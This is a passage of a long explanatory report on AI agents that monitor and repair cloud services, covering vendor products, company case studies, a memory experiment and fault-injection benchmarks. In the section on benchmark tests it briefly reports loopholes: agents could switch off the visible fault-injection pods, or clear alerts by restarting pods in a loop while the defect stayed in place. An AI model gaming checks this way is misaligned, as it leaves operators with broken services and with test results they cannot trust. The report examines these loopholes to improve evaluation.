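The first fault disabled public network access to a database, which cut off the web app that used it. An alert fired at 07:59, and by 08:10 the agent had found the cause. It proposed three remedies. Samaddar approved the quickest at 08:16, and the agent applied it within a minute. It then queried the telemetry again and found that all 80 of the app's recent database calls before the repair had failed, while all 65 calls after it had succeeded. The incident lasted 20 minutes, including six spent waiting for approval.

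Those six minutes were arguably worth it. The quickest fix reopened the database to public access and allowed traffic from any Azure service, including other customers' services. Samaddar warns against using it in production. In a real company, somebody might have closed that access on purpose. An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still propose a repair that sacrifices security for speed, and the owner may reasonably want to make that decision themselves.

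The second incident shows the opposite problem. Runaway processes were using up a virtual machine's processor, and 32 of the incident's 39 minutes passed before anybody approved the agent's first request, a read-only command to list the busiest processes. The wait could have been longer at night, with the engineer asleep. Letting the agent run harmless diagnostic commands without approval, but still requiring approval for repairs, would have removed most of the delay at little risk.

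The check after this repair was weaker than in the database incident. The agent tried to measure processor use directly, but its commands failed because of formatting errors, so it listed the busiest processes again. The list showed that the two processes the agent had stopped were no longer running, but it did not measure total processor use, which had triggered the alert. Samaddar nevertheless reports that processor use had returned to normal.

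Neither incident is a good test of how well the agent diagnoses faults. Before the processor fault, Samaddar had told it what the test processes looked like and when it could safely stop them. After each incident the agent wrote down lessons, such as a more reliable command for measuring processor use. Causing the same faults again would show whether it applies those lessons.

### Agents that investigate without acting

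Microsoft sells another operations agent with far less freedom. The Azure Copilot Observability Agent connects logs, metrics and traces from different systems and points engineers to the likely cause of a fault. When the agent became generally available in mid-2026, GeekWire reported that it would not restart a resource or change a configuration. A preview feature called "autonomous operations" let it start investigating without a prompt, but its autonomy covered only monitoring and diagnosis.

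Months earlier, Microsoft had released Azure SRE Agent, which can do both, so the limit on the newer product looks more like a decision about what to permit than a technical barrier. Brendan Burns, a Microsoft vice president, presents the newer product as a step towards operations agents that also act.

An agent that cannot act may still save a lot of work. In Microsoft's product announcement *Rethinking cloud operations with agentic observability*, a manager at one customer, the accounting firm KPMG, estimates that the agent frees 250 engineering hours a month. The announcement doesn't explain how KPMG arrived at that figure. The manager also credits the agent with faster remediation, though engineers still have to carry out the remedies.

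Competitors have similar products. Datadog, a monitoring company, made its Bits AI SRE agent generally available in December 2025, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released its DevOps Agent in spring 2026. GeekWire describes the AWS agent as comparable to Microsoft's. AWS and Microsoft charge by usage, not per user, so every false alarm can trigger an investigation that the customer pays for. This gives customers a reason to fix noisy alerts before connecting an agent to them.

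Customers typically start with an agent that can read but not change anything, according to one of the posts collected in Microsoft's *azure sre agent*. The post describes work with a customer whose website ran on a single Windows server. Its author found that the quality of diagnosis depended more on the available evidence than on the model. The agent could quickly find the cause of a problem when it had web logs, disk metrics and configuration changes, but it struggled when some of these were missing, as a human engineer would. Azure does not collect a Windows server's web request logs in a central place by default, so an agent connected to a new server may miss much of what it needs until somebody sets up collection.

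### The November 2026 announcements

Microsoft extended Azure SRE Agent in several directions in November 2026. The new features are still in preview.

The most restricted version opens inside Azure Container Apps, a service for hosting applications. A developer clicks a button and asks a question, such as why the latest release failed to start. The agent asks for approval before it reads anything, uses the developer's own access rights and cannot change the app. When the session ends, Azure deletes the environment the agent ran in, leaving only a transcript that the developer can download. This protects the customer's data, but it also means the agent retains nothing from earlier sessions.

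The full agent can now join a chat in Microsoft Teams. According to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* (2026), administrators can allow each action, require approval for it or block it. This gives them more precise control than choosing between two modes. They could allow the harmless diagnostic command over which Samaddar lost half an hour while still requiring approval to open a database to the public.

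Agents can also ask one another for help. In an example invented by Microsoft, the checkout service of an online shop slows down at 2:07 a.m. The checkout team's agent traces the delay to a network gateway that belongs to another team and asks that team's agent to investigate. The second agent finds a recent configuration change and recommends reversing it. The checkout agent has no access to the gateway, so an engineer on the networking team approves the rollback, and the shop recovers at 2:21.

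In this arrangement, an agent does not gain another agent's powers by sending it a request. Each agent accepts requests only from callers its team has approved, and a person, not another agent, approves the rollback. But the engineer in the example receives a diagnosis that two agents have already agreed on, and may be less inclined to question it.

Azure SRE Agent can now also investigate on AWS and Google Cloud. Google Cloud connections start with read access. Even if a connection is switched to write access, the agent has only the rights that the customer has granted within Google Cloud.

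### Six products compared

The table shows what owners can let six of these products do. Azure SRE Agent's defaults are those Microsoft documented before the November announcements.

| Product | What it monitors | What it may do without approval | How it checks a repair | What it keeps | Starting settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit app monitoring (May 2026) | Whether the app is up | Email the owner about downtime | Leaves this to the owner | Recent uptime history | Investigates when the owner asks |
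| Replit Monitoring Agent | Error logs, HTTP errors, latency | Write a fix and, with auto-publish on, deploy it | Validates it by a method the launch post does not explain | Logs and resolved alerts, for 30 days | Owner chooses whether to turn on fixes and publishing |
| Intuned self-healing projects | Runs, logs and traces | Fix, merge and deploy, depending on the level | Confirms the fault before fixing it | Owner's instructions for each action | Owner switches on each level |
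| Azure SRE Agent | Incoming alerts and connected telemetry | Review: investigate and send messages. Autonomous: any change its access allows | Queried telemetry again in Samaddar's demonstration | Causes, remedies and team preferences | New agent: Review. Response plans and scheduled tasks: Autonomous |
| SRE Agent in Container Apps | One app's settings, releases, metrics and logs | Nothing; it asks even before reading | Leaves this to the developer | Nothing except a transcript the developer can download | Starts when the developer clicks |
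| Azure Copilot Observability Agent | Logs, metrics and traces | Investigate | Leaves this to engineers | Not specified at launch | Cannot change resources |

The entries on checking are the vaguest. Vendors have to specify which actions an agent may take, because customers must configure them, but they don't have to specify how the agent decides that a repair has worked. Yet an owner who turns on automatic deployment depends on that decision more than on any other.

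### Microsoft's published results

Microsoft has also published totals from its own use of Azure SRE Agent. These are closer to evidence of success than a settings page is, but they are hard to reconcile.

*Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the agent had saved more than 20,000 engineering hours in total. *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) gave the same number in March 2026 as a monthly rate, "over 20,000 engineering hours saved every month". Another version of that post, apparently a later edit, omits "every month". *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the agent had saved more than 50,000 hours over nine months.

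Saving 20,000 hours a month would have totaled 180,000 hours over nine months, so the monthly wording was probably a mistake. The other totals are compatible. If they count from the same date, the saving averaged about 6,500 hours a month between November and April. The totals are estimates because nobody can observe how long an engineer would have spent on an incident that the agent handled. One version of the product's dashboard labels the figure "Estimated engineering time saved".

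The incident counts are more difficult. Jain wrote of more than 35,000 incidents "mitigated". A month later AbdulAziz gave the same number as incidents "handled autonomously" by the agent. In August, Microsoft cited more than 1.5 million incidents processed, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. Each wording allows a different reading:

- "Mitigated" should mean that the service recovered. It leaves open whether the agent made the repair or helped an engineer to make it.
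- "Handled autonomously" could mean that the agent repaired the fault alone. It could also mean that the agent investigated without a prompt and passed its findings to an engineer.
- "Processed" may mean only that the agent received an incident and examined it, whatever happened next.
- "Up to 50%" gives a maximum. It might describe the best team or the best month, and it is compatible with a much lower average.

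AbdulAziz's post seems to use "handled" broadly. It describes the agent as "resolving some issues autonomously", with people approving actions where required. An engineer quoted in the post praises the agent's help with quota requests, in which a customer asks for a higher limit on some resource. Granting these automatically is useful, but a count that included them would be a poor measure of the agent's ability to end an outage.

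The total rose roughly 43-fold in less than five months, from 35,000 to 1.5 million. Even if the agent resolved half of the 1.5 million, those alone would be a 21-fold increase over the earlier total. Wider use explains some of the increase, since Microsoft counted 1,300 agents in March and 3,000 internal services in August, although these are different units. The August incident total also has no stated period. Most of the increase probably reflects either a broader definition of an incident or the difference between processing an incident and repairing it, but the posts don't make clear which.

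The dashboard in Microsoft's product sorts incidents into those the agent resolved alone, those it assisted with, those a person resolved, and those still waiting for someone. Its headline measure, called the "agent-supported resolution rate" in one version of the documentation and the "Success Rate" in another, counts every incident that the agent either resolved or assisted with. If the agent resolves 5 of a team's 100 incidents alone and assists with 75, and people resolve the other 20 themselves, the success rate is 80%.

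The definition of the third category, incidents "mitigated by user", also varies. On one page, a person resolves these incidents with information from the agent, while on another, the person resolves them without any help. Two teams using different definitions could report very different amounts of assistance for the same work.

The dashboard's quality score comes from an automated evaluation that rates each finished task from 1 to 5 according to how well the agent met the request. The average combines incidents with scheduled reports and ordinary conversations, so an agent that writes good daily reports could score well while handling outages badly.

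According to AbdulAziz, the Azure App Service team took an average of 40.5 hours to mitigate incidents when people worked alone, and 3 minutes with the agent. The two figures probably cover different mixtures of incidents, since engineers do not usually leave a serious outage for a day and a half. If the agent takes the simple cases and people keep the hard ones, the agent will look faster even if it saves no time on any given case.

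The Azure Container Apps team reports that 89% of engineers' responses to the agent's diagnoses were positive. This is encouraging, but it measures satisfaction rather than accuracy. An engineer may approve of a plausible diagnosis before finding out that it was wrong, and engineers who ignored the agent may not have responded at all.

Customers' figures are similarly hard to interpret. Ecolab, an early adopter, cut its daily performance alerts from 30–40 to fewer than 10. The agent may have helped remove the causes, or the company may have stopped alerting on things that did not matter. Both are improvements, but only the first makes the service more reliable. InEight, a software company, reports spending 80% less time investigating incidents, but this figure does not measure how often the investigations reached the right answer.

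Microsoft could settle most of this by publishing a single table. For a stated period, the table would divide incidents by severity and type, list quota requests separately, and show how many incidents the agent resolved alone, how many it resolved after a person approved the action, and how many it only investigated. The dashboard already provides much of this, since it breaks incidents down by outcome and severity. Judging quality would also require the share of repaired incidents that returned within, say, a week, and the time to recovery for comparable incidents without the agent. Ideally, those comparable incidents would come from services that Microsoft had chosen at random to go without the agent for a few months.

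## Engineering teams' accounts of agents that maintain their products

Engineers at several companies have published accounts of agents they built to maintain their own products. Unlike Microsoft's totals, these accounts show who did what during a single repair. The most useful ones include clock times, abandoned designs and the exact point where a person takes over. Most come from companies that sell tools for this kind of work.

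### From complaint to deployed fix at PostHog

PostHog sells software that records and analyses how people use apps and websites. It also runs small agents called scouts, which read part of this data on a schedule and report problems. A coding agent can then pick up a report and open a pull request. Andy Maguire, who helps build the system, describes one case in *6-7 loops we use every day to make PostHog self-driving*, a September 2026 PostHog post.

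The case began on August 28, when another AI agent, working on a customer's project, reported a missing tool. The agent was trying to define events (the user actions that PostHog records, such as a click on "buy") before any had occurred. PostHog's toolkit for agents had a tool for editing a definition but none for creating one, so the agent sent a dummy event for each definition it needed and then edited the resulting definition.

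| Time | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:28 | Reported the missing tool | Customer's agent |
| About 11:33 | Checked that nobody was already working on it, then wrote a report | Scout |
| About 11:41 | Opened a pull request | Coding agent |
| 11:41–14:22 | Reviewed and revised the code several times | AI reviewers and Maguire |
| 14:22 | Approved the change | Maguire |
| 17:27 | Gave the command to merge | Maguire |
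| By 18:56 | Change live in production | Deployment system |

Getting from the complaint to a pull request took only 13 minutes of the seven and a half hours, so faster agents would have made little difference. The longest wait, just over three hours, came between Maguire's approval and the merge. The time spent on the earlier review was more useful, because the first version of the fix had shortcomings and the final one included tests and further changes to the server code. The job was also fairly small, since PostHog's server could already create definitions and agents only lacked a tool for requesting them.

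The agents needed Maguire's approval. According to PostHog's *Self-driving FAQ*, they work on a separate branch of the code and cannot merge it. This puts them at level 4 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, where the engineer acts as approver.

The scout keeps notes on what it reported and what PostHog released, and checks that a fix has held before it closes the issue. PostHog's *What is a Scout?* also describes a separate scout that re-examines "resolved" reports after a waiting period. Maguire's timeline ends with the deployment, so the case is better evidence that the repair was fast than that it lasted. This kind of fix is also hard to check, because if only a few agents a month need to create a definition, a month without complaints is weak evidence that the fix worked.

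An earlier case shows why PostHog collects complaints from agents. In June, an agent tried to make a table of data refresh every 12 hours. PostHog's server reported success but ignored the setting, so error monitoring had no error to detect. The scout first reported the defect on June 10, as a low priority because the affected agents had still finished their tasks. On June 12 an agent could not finish its task, and the scout reported the defect again. Another agent traced the cause and opened a pull request with three regression tests, which PostHog marked as needing human review. This partly answers Tane's objection that agents started by alerts find only what somebody thought to monitor, because nobody had to foresee this defect, although PostHog did have to think of asking for complaints.

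### Three agents and a ticket at LaunchDarkly

LaunchDarkly sells feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off without a new deployment. The team that keeps its platform running receives a steady flow of alerts and reports of failed deployments. Salem (2026), in *Stories from the Factory Floor*, describes how three agents now take an alert as far as an open pull request:

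1. The triage agent reads the logs and the definition of the alert, and decides whether the problem is real. If it has at least medium confidence, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work.
2. The validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and send it to a person.
3. The implementation agent makes the change, opens a pull request and asks the engineer on call to review it.

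Getting the agents to pass work to one another was harder than getting any of them to do its own job. In Salem's first design, the triage agent posted its findings in Slack and added an emoji that was supposed to start the next agent. This worked when Salem added the emoji by hand, but the automatic trigger often failed, which stopped the whole chain and left nothing to retry. A Jira ticket, by contrast, stays in a known state if a step fails, so the team can see where the work stopped and resume from there.

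The next problem was that five alerts about one error could produce five almost identical pull requests. Each failure now gets a key made from its stable details, such as the service, the alert's name and the fixed parts of the error message. The system looks for that key before opening a ticket, during validation and before opening a pull request.

The validator checks the plan before anyone writes code, but Salem describes no equivalent check after the merge. If the same failure returns, the key shows that an earlier fix failed, and the system escalates the case to a person. This will miss a repair that stopped the alert but broke something else.

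LaunchDarkly's connection to GitHub needed a real person's authorisation, so the agents' pull requests appear under that person's name. This could mislead reviewers, who might read a trusted colleague's code less carefully than an agent's.

### An agent that deploys its own repairs

Martin Seifert has given an agent more freedom than PostHog or LaunchDarkly gives theirs. It looks after scheduled jobs that move data between systems. The first version only read the logs of failed jobs and sent a diagnosis to a chat channel. In *My pipeline inspector got hands*, Seifert (2026) explains letting the agent make repairs after its diagnoses had proved correct for a period.

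When a job fails, the agent reads the log, the runs before and after it, and the job's source code, then classifies the failure. A temporary fault leads to a single retry. For a fault in the code or configuration, the agent edits the files on the main branch, deploys the change and reruns the job. If that run fails too, the system undoes the change. For other failures, such as bad data from an outside source, the agent diagnoses the problem but takes no action.

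Most of the limits are built into the tool that makes the changes rather than written in the agent's instructions, so the agent cannot reason its way around them. The tool will not act if the agent has already tried to repair that run or if the job has had three attempts in 24 hours. It also requires the agent to report high confidence, which is a weaker safeguard because the agent rates its own confidence.

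Seifert also built a kill switch, a table in which somebody can disable retries or fixes. The agent may take any action that has no entry in the table. The opposite default would be safer, since losing the table's contents would then stop the agent.

Running the job again is a stronger check than rereading the code. But a job can load the wrong figures without raising an error, and then nothing triggers the rollback. The arrangement probably suits data jobs better than an online shop's checkout, because a company can usually reload yesterday's data but can't easily win back customers who gave up on a purchase.

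paddo (2026), in *I Built the Factory*, draws the line one step earlier. After each deployment, paddo's system watches the service's error rate for 30 minutes and compares it with the same half hour on each of the previous seven days. It also looks for error messages that the service has never logged before. If something looks wrong, it prepares a pull request that reverses the change, but a person has to merge and deploy it. For the moment the watch only records problems and cannot stop a release. paddo had the system in production within ten days of writing the specification, and calls it "fast, not proven."

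### Repairing a product that gives varying answers

Seifert's agent can learn something from a single re-run because a data job usually behaves the same way twice. That doesn't hold for Moneybot, the AI financial assistant in the payments app Cash App, which may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. *Autohealing Moneybot* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that repair such faults by comparing failure rates.

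In one case, a customer asked whether their account was personal or business, and Moneybot answered "personal" without looking it up. An agent wrote a test conversation that reproduced the situation, along with a rule that Moneybot must not state the account type unless a tool has returned it. A language model judges whether each answer obeys the rule. The system runs the conversation ten times to measure how often the fault occurs, and up to twenty times if the fault appears only once. It then tries a fix, measures the rate again, and opens a pull request with the results attached. Engineers decide what counts as good behaviour and what to release.

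Over about three months, the system helped produce more than 40 verified fixes. It also found that more than 100 reported faults no longer occurred. The second figure is less certain if it comes from the same ten runs, because a fault that affects one conversation in ten has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten attempts. Some of the 100 faults may therefore still occur.

### What companies' own accounts can establish

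One well-documented case can show that something is possible. PostHog gives its pull request numbers and its code is public, so outsiders can check much of Maguire's account. The accounts are also good evidence of how teams divide work between agents and people. Salem's account of the failed emoji trigger is particularly believable because a company gains little by inventing a failed design.

The accounts are much weaker evidence of how often agents succeed. Salem gives no success rate, and a single good example from PostHog does not show how many reports produced nothing useful. Selection also biases the accounts, because a team that switched its agent off after a bad month has less reason to write about it.

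Several of the accounts also come from companies with products to sell. PostHog offers its scouts to customers, and Salem's post ends with an invitation to join a waiting list for LaunchDarkly's tools. In another LaunchDarkly post, an engineer ships a bug and the company's automated system rolls it back before most users see it. This may well be accurate, but a company would be less likely to publish a story about its system shipping a bug that an engineer had to catch.

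PostHog's *Anatomy of a pull request* reports that one customer, the health assistant Juno, merges roughly 90% of the pull requests it receives from the system. A high merge rate could also result from easy problems or lenient reviewers, and it doesn't show how many of the fixes lasted.

### Learning without retraining the model

Retraining changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The agents in these accounts instead save text or code that later runs will use, which takes four main forms:

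- **Notes.** PostHog's scouts keep a scratchpad that they read at the start of each run. One scout reported a missing setting and wrote itself a note: "promote to P2 if a second blocked report lands." Later that day another agent ran into the same problem, and the next run read the note and raised the priority. No programmer had written that rule.
- **Revised instructions.** A scout's job description is mostly plain English, which people and agents can both edit. PostHog has a scout that audits the others and flags any that report too much or too little.
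- **New tests.** Nguyen and colleagues turn newly discovered faults into permanent test conversations, so that a later change cannot quietly bring the fault back.
- **New alert rules.** An agent can write a small program that watches for the fault it has just repaired and starts the next investigation with a likely cause.

Tests depend less than notes on the next agent's judgement. A test can block a bad change whether or not the agent remembers the incident that prompted it, but a note only helps if a later agent finds it, realises that it applies and follows it.

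Saved lessons can also be wrong. LaunchDarkly's system ignores a recurring failure if a person has already declined to fix it, so Salem labels those cases separately from cases that an agent could not finish. If both had the same label, the system would treat an unexamined fault as one that somebody had chosen not to fix, and would ignore it when it recurred.

### A controlled comparison of agents with and without memory

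Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, tested whether this kind of memory improves repairs. They generated a sequence of 200 incidents by injecting faults, often several at once, into four open-source applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the same sequence under four conditions. In one, it had no memory of earlier incidents. In another, an automatic search gave it records of past incidents with similar text. In a third, it read summaries of past incidents and chose which records to consult.

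The fourth condition was the researchers' own system. After each repair, the agent wrote a "playbook" explaining how to recognise and fix that kind of fault, and a "detector", an ordinary program that checks for the fault and points to the playbook. One detector looks for services that refer to a missing configuration file. Detectors run without a language model, so continuous monitoring costs very little.

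| Memory | Found the cause | Repaired the fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Past incidents, found by text similarity | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Past incidents, chosen by the agent | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| Playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

The agent did slightly better with playbooks than with no memory, but the difference was under three percentage points in 200 incidents, which could easily be due to chance. The harm from badly organised memory was much clearer, as the agent's success rate fell by half when it chose from its own past incidents. Li and colleagues found that it tended to settle on an early match and keep pursuing that explanation after the evidence pointed to a different cause.

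The main benefit of playbooks was speed. In a second experiment, the researchers let the system learn from 50 incidents, froze its memory and gave it 30 new incidents with causes it had seen before. The median time before the agent declared that it had finished fell from 584 seconds without memory to 282 seconds with it, and the agent used less than half as much text. These times include incidents that it had not actually resolved. The agent was no more successful with memory, solving 18 of the 30 incidents compared with 19 without it.

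On 30 incidents with unfamiliar causes, the agent solved 17 both with and without memory. The detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks in 9 of the incidents, but the agent examined and discarded them. These playbooks added some processing but did not measurably reduce accuracy.

These results probably overstate the benefit for a typical service. The researchers built every incident from a fixed set of known faults, so causes recurred more regularly than they might in a real company. They also designed the winning system themselves. *Incident Memory* (2026), a study of a different design, also found that memory works best when incidents recur and staff describe their actions consistently. It concludes that only studies of deployed systems can show whether memory shortens repairs, because in existing records an incident's difficulty also affects whether staff consult past knowledge.

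Results from companies do not yet show how much agents benefit from memory of past work. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026) reports that agents that learn from past investigations help engineers at Figma, a design-software company, resolve complex alerts about 70% faster. But these agents also query company systems and draft fixes, so the figure does not isolate the effect of memory.

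### Learning from business outcomes

So far the agents have mostly learned about faults. The public evidence that they learn which changes attract or retain customers seems to consist of designs and anecdotes.

Replit uses an agent to find problems in its product and write changes to address them. According to *Most "self-improving" AI agents don't actually improve*, changes that pass an automated test go into an experiment with real users, and a person reads the results and decides whether to release, revise or drop each one. AWS has published a design in which an agent uses the results of earlier experiments to decide what to try next. PostHog's *What if your product built itself?* lists learning from rejected pull requests and failed deployments among the things the company still wants to get good at.

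To test convincingly whether an agent learns about a business from past experiments, a company could give two agents the same product and let only one read the results. If that agent's later proposals succeeded more often, it would have learned something about the business. A small company would struggle to run this test, because an online shop that needs three months per experiment would get only four results a year.

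### Tane, Robinson and the case for self-improving software

Tane thinks self-improving software is inevitable and compares it to training a neural network, in which a program measures how far the network's output is from the desired output and works backwards to adjust the weights. Tane treats a product's code as the weights and everything its users do, from clicks to cancellations, as the output. Agents already write code quickly, but companies still decide what to change in weekly or quarterly meetings, often based on a few recordings and the loudest complaints. Reading all the evidence used to require scarce human judgement, which Tane believes models can now supply cheaply. The software could also improve its own monitoring and repair tools, which would make each round of improvement easier than the last.

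The comparison with training is weakest at the most important step, which is measuring an error and tracing its causes. Training works because the error is a number and each weight's contribution to it can be calculated. There is no equivalent calculation for a fall in sales, and people may disagree about whether sales were the right thing to measure. Tane's diagram includes "fitness functions", which define what counts as an improvement, but somebody has to write them. Langfuse's *AI is eating AI engineering* (2026) warns that a fully automated loop will pursue a target that was incomplete to begin with and becomes outdated as people change their minds. That warning holds even though Langfuse sells tools for evaluating AI products and so benefits if people stay involved.

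Dan Robinson of Detail, another company that sells developer tools, is more sceptical about current practice. Robinson (2026) writes in *Towards Self-Driving Codebases* that engineers still drive basically all "real" software work. In the first half of 2026, many companies handed as much work as possible to large numbers of agents, and Robinson thinks they got a lot of dubious code and little excellent software. Robinson blames the agents' surroundings more than the models. Agents introduce bugs in places they cannot see or test, such as connections to outside services, and they repeat mistakes because a correction given to one agent does not reach the others.

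Robinson still wants agents to find and fix most bugs, diagnose production errors and run routine experiments on sign-up pages. Robinson and Tane therefore disagree mainly about what is missing and what people will do afterwards. Tane wants people to stop deciding what gets fixed next, while Robinson expects the important ideas to keep coming from people who know the customers well.

The accounts from 2026 fit Robinson's description of the present better. PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Cash App all keep a person between the agent and production, and Seifert removed the person only for one narrow kind of job. Robinson expects memory to come mostly from waiting for better tools, which may be too relaxed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a plausible way of storing past incidents did far more harm than having no memory.

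Access is a more immediate limit. When one of LaunchDarkly's scheduled browser tests fails, the agents stop at "insufficient evidence" because the screenshots and traces are in a system they cannot access. A more capable model would have the same problem until an engineer gave it access.

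## Tests on live services with injected faults

Companies seldom report a success rate for their agents, and vendors' totals leave it unclear what counts as an incident. Researchers avoid both problems by running a demonstration service, breaking it on purpose and asking an agent to repair it. They know the cause of each incident because they introduced it, and they can count every failure.

### Breaking a service on purpose

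Most of these tests run on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs the parts of an application across several machines and restarts them when they crash. A demonstration shop might have 20 separate services for its cart, catalogue, payments and so on. Each runs in one or more pods, the smallest units that Kubernetes manages. A test usually has four steps:

1. Researchers deploy the application and send it a steady stream of simulated customers.
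2. A program injects a fault. It might change the network port on which one service listens, so that calls from the other services fail.
3. The agent investigates with an engineer's tools. It can read logs, metrics and traces, and run commands that change the system.
4. The researchers compare the agent's diagnosis with the fault they injected and check whether the service has recovered.

The 2024 Sock Shop test injected faults into one small service, and two people scored the results by reading transcripts. AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025, are larger and automate the scoring. AIOpsLab splits an incident into four tasks: detecting the fault, finding the faulty component, identifying the cause and repairing the fault. According to Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab, GPT-4 with only a command line succeeded on 69% of the detection tasks but only 27% of the repair tasks. OpsAgent, a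 more elaborate agent that also used GPT-4, succeeded on 67% of the repair tasks.

Both tests had loopholes. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that the programs that injected the faults ran as visible pods, so an agent could find them and switch them off. In ITBench, an agent could also pass 8 of 18 repair problems by restarting pods in a loop, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

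### SREGym's 90 problems

Clark and colleagues built SREGym to close these loopholes and add harder faults. It hides the fault-injection programs. Its 90 problems are set in applications such as a hotel-booking site, a social network and a train-ticket service, and the faults range from mistyped settings and buggy code to failing disks. For each problem, the agent has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and then a repair.

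In half the runs, the researchers added noise, meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a pod that crashes and restarts. Two began every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes. Real services have many such disturbances, and an engineer has to recognise that they are not the problem.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marks the diagnosis against a checklist of nine yes-or-no questions. There are three questions each on where the fault began, what it was and how far its effects spread. If the fault is a wrong port number, for example, the diagnosis should name the right service, state the incorrect number and avoid blaming healthy services. At least seven answers must be "yes", so a diagnosis that completely misses one of the three topics will fail.

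A human expert marked 100 of the diagnoses and agreed with the model on 95. Agreement fell to 85 when GPT-5.4 did the marking, so the diagnosis rates could shift by several points with a different judge. The repair rates avoid this weakness because a program written for each problem checks that the fault has gone and that the system is healthy, using evidence such as the share of customers' requests that succeed.

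Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent designed for this kind of work, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent tried every problem three times with noise and three times without.

| Agent and model | Diagnosed: quiet / noisy | Repaired: quiet / noisy | Both: quiet / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
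| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Agents diagnosed the fault in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and repaired it in 40.4% to 78.5%. The model mattered more than the agent built around it, since without noise the Stratus agent repaired nearly twice as many faults with Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5.

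Noise lowered every diagnosis rate. The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly and then interpret later evidence as supporting it. In one problem, the researchers set a wrong password on a database, but agents often blamed a memory shortage. One agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause and still chose memory. Li and colleagues saw much the same behavior when they gave agents records of past incidents.

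### Failing disks and retry storms

The agents handled familiar application faults fairly well. In runs without noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 61% of the 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took from AIOpsLab and ITBench. On the 13 problems with kinds of failure new in SREGym, the rates were 28% for Claude Code, 18% for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, and 15% for Codex.

These figures for new failures are uncertain because they come from only 39 runs per agent. Claude Code did better on new failures with noise (49%) than without it (28%), probably by chance. But all three agents did much worse on new failures than on familiar ones.

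The agents gave their worst diagnoses when the fault was a failing disk. The disk returned occasional read errors, and the databases stored on it crashed with the message "input/output error", which would lead an engineer to check the disk. In nine runs without noise, three for each of the three agents, no diagnosis satisfied more than two of the nine questions. The agents blamed dropped connections, too much traffic or poor error handling in the application, and never suggested a hardware fault.

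Metastable failures were also hard. In these, a brief disturbance pushes a service into a bad state that continues after the disturbance ends. In one problem, each call between the hotel site's services times out after 50 milliseconds, and the caller may retry it 30 times. The site is receiving 3,000 requests a second when a short burst of other work slows its processors. Calls start to time out, and the retries add work that causes more timeouts. In the worst case, retries turn 3,000 requests a second into 93,000.

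A metastable failure in SREGym is caused by both a fault in the application, such as an incorrect retry setting, and a shortage of resources that left the service vulnerable. The shortage produces no error message, so agents usually found only the application fault. Codex once found the shortage but then dismissed the application fault as a side effect. No agent connected the two causes in any run, although some corrected the retry setting and restarted the service, which restored it.

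### Repair without a correct diagnosis

Depending on the agent and the noise, agents repaired the fault in 68% to 89% of runs when their diagnosis was right, and in 22% to 62% when it was wrong. Sometimes a standard remedy for the symptoms was enough despite the wrong diagnosis, and sometimes the agent noticed that the fault had persisted and tried a different explanation. A correct diagnosis clearly helps, but an owner who only wants the service back can often get that from an agent that has misunderstood the problem.

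Stratus can act on a doubtful diagnosis because it can undo its actions. It treats a group of commands as a transaction. If the system is less healthy afterwards than before, Stratus undoes the whole group and tries something else. Its designers call this rule "transactional no-regression". *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, compares it to a rollback mechanism and finds that the evidence for such safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

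Like any rollback, the mechanism can't restore lost data by itself, and it works only if the agent's measurements show that the system has got worse.

Clark and colleagues, several of whom helped build Stratus, credit its undo-and-retry mechanism for its repair rate of 78.5%, the highest in the test. Stratus's lead over Claude Code with the same model is three percentage points in 270 runs, which could easily be chance, and they did not test Stratus with the mechanism switched off.

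The number of retries is better evidence. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. With noise, it often ran out of time and averaged only 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its repair rate in those cases fell from 62% to 44%. Retrying probably helps, but an agent may not have time for it.

### Sixty faults in an hour

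On-call engineers have to deal with overlapping faults without being asked to fix each one. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts an agent in charge of a live application for a nominal 90 minutes. About sixty faults arrive during the first hour, and they arrive four times as fast at the end of that hour as at the start. The test software removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 11.

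A timer starts the agent every 120 seconds, and each run can last up to 110 seconds. The agent sees every alert so far and any notes it saved earlier, but nobody tells it that a fault has begun or which alerts come from the same fault. Even when the active faults are known, 39% to 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one of them.

Some of the faults come from ordinary code changes. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects valid prices below one dollar. Each faulty code change passes the service's unit tests, as bugs that reach production often do. The agent can respond by restarting a service, rolling it back, changing a setting, running more copies of the service, or patching the code and deploying a new build.

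### The Marathon-Score

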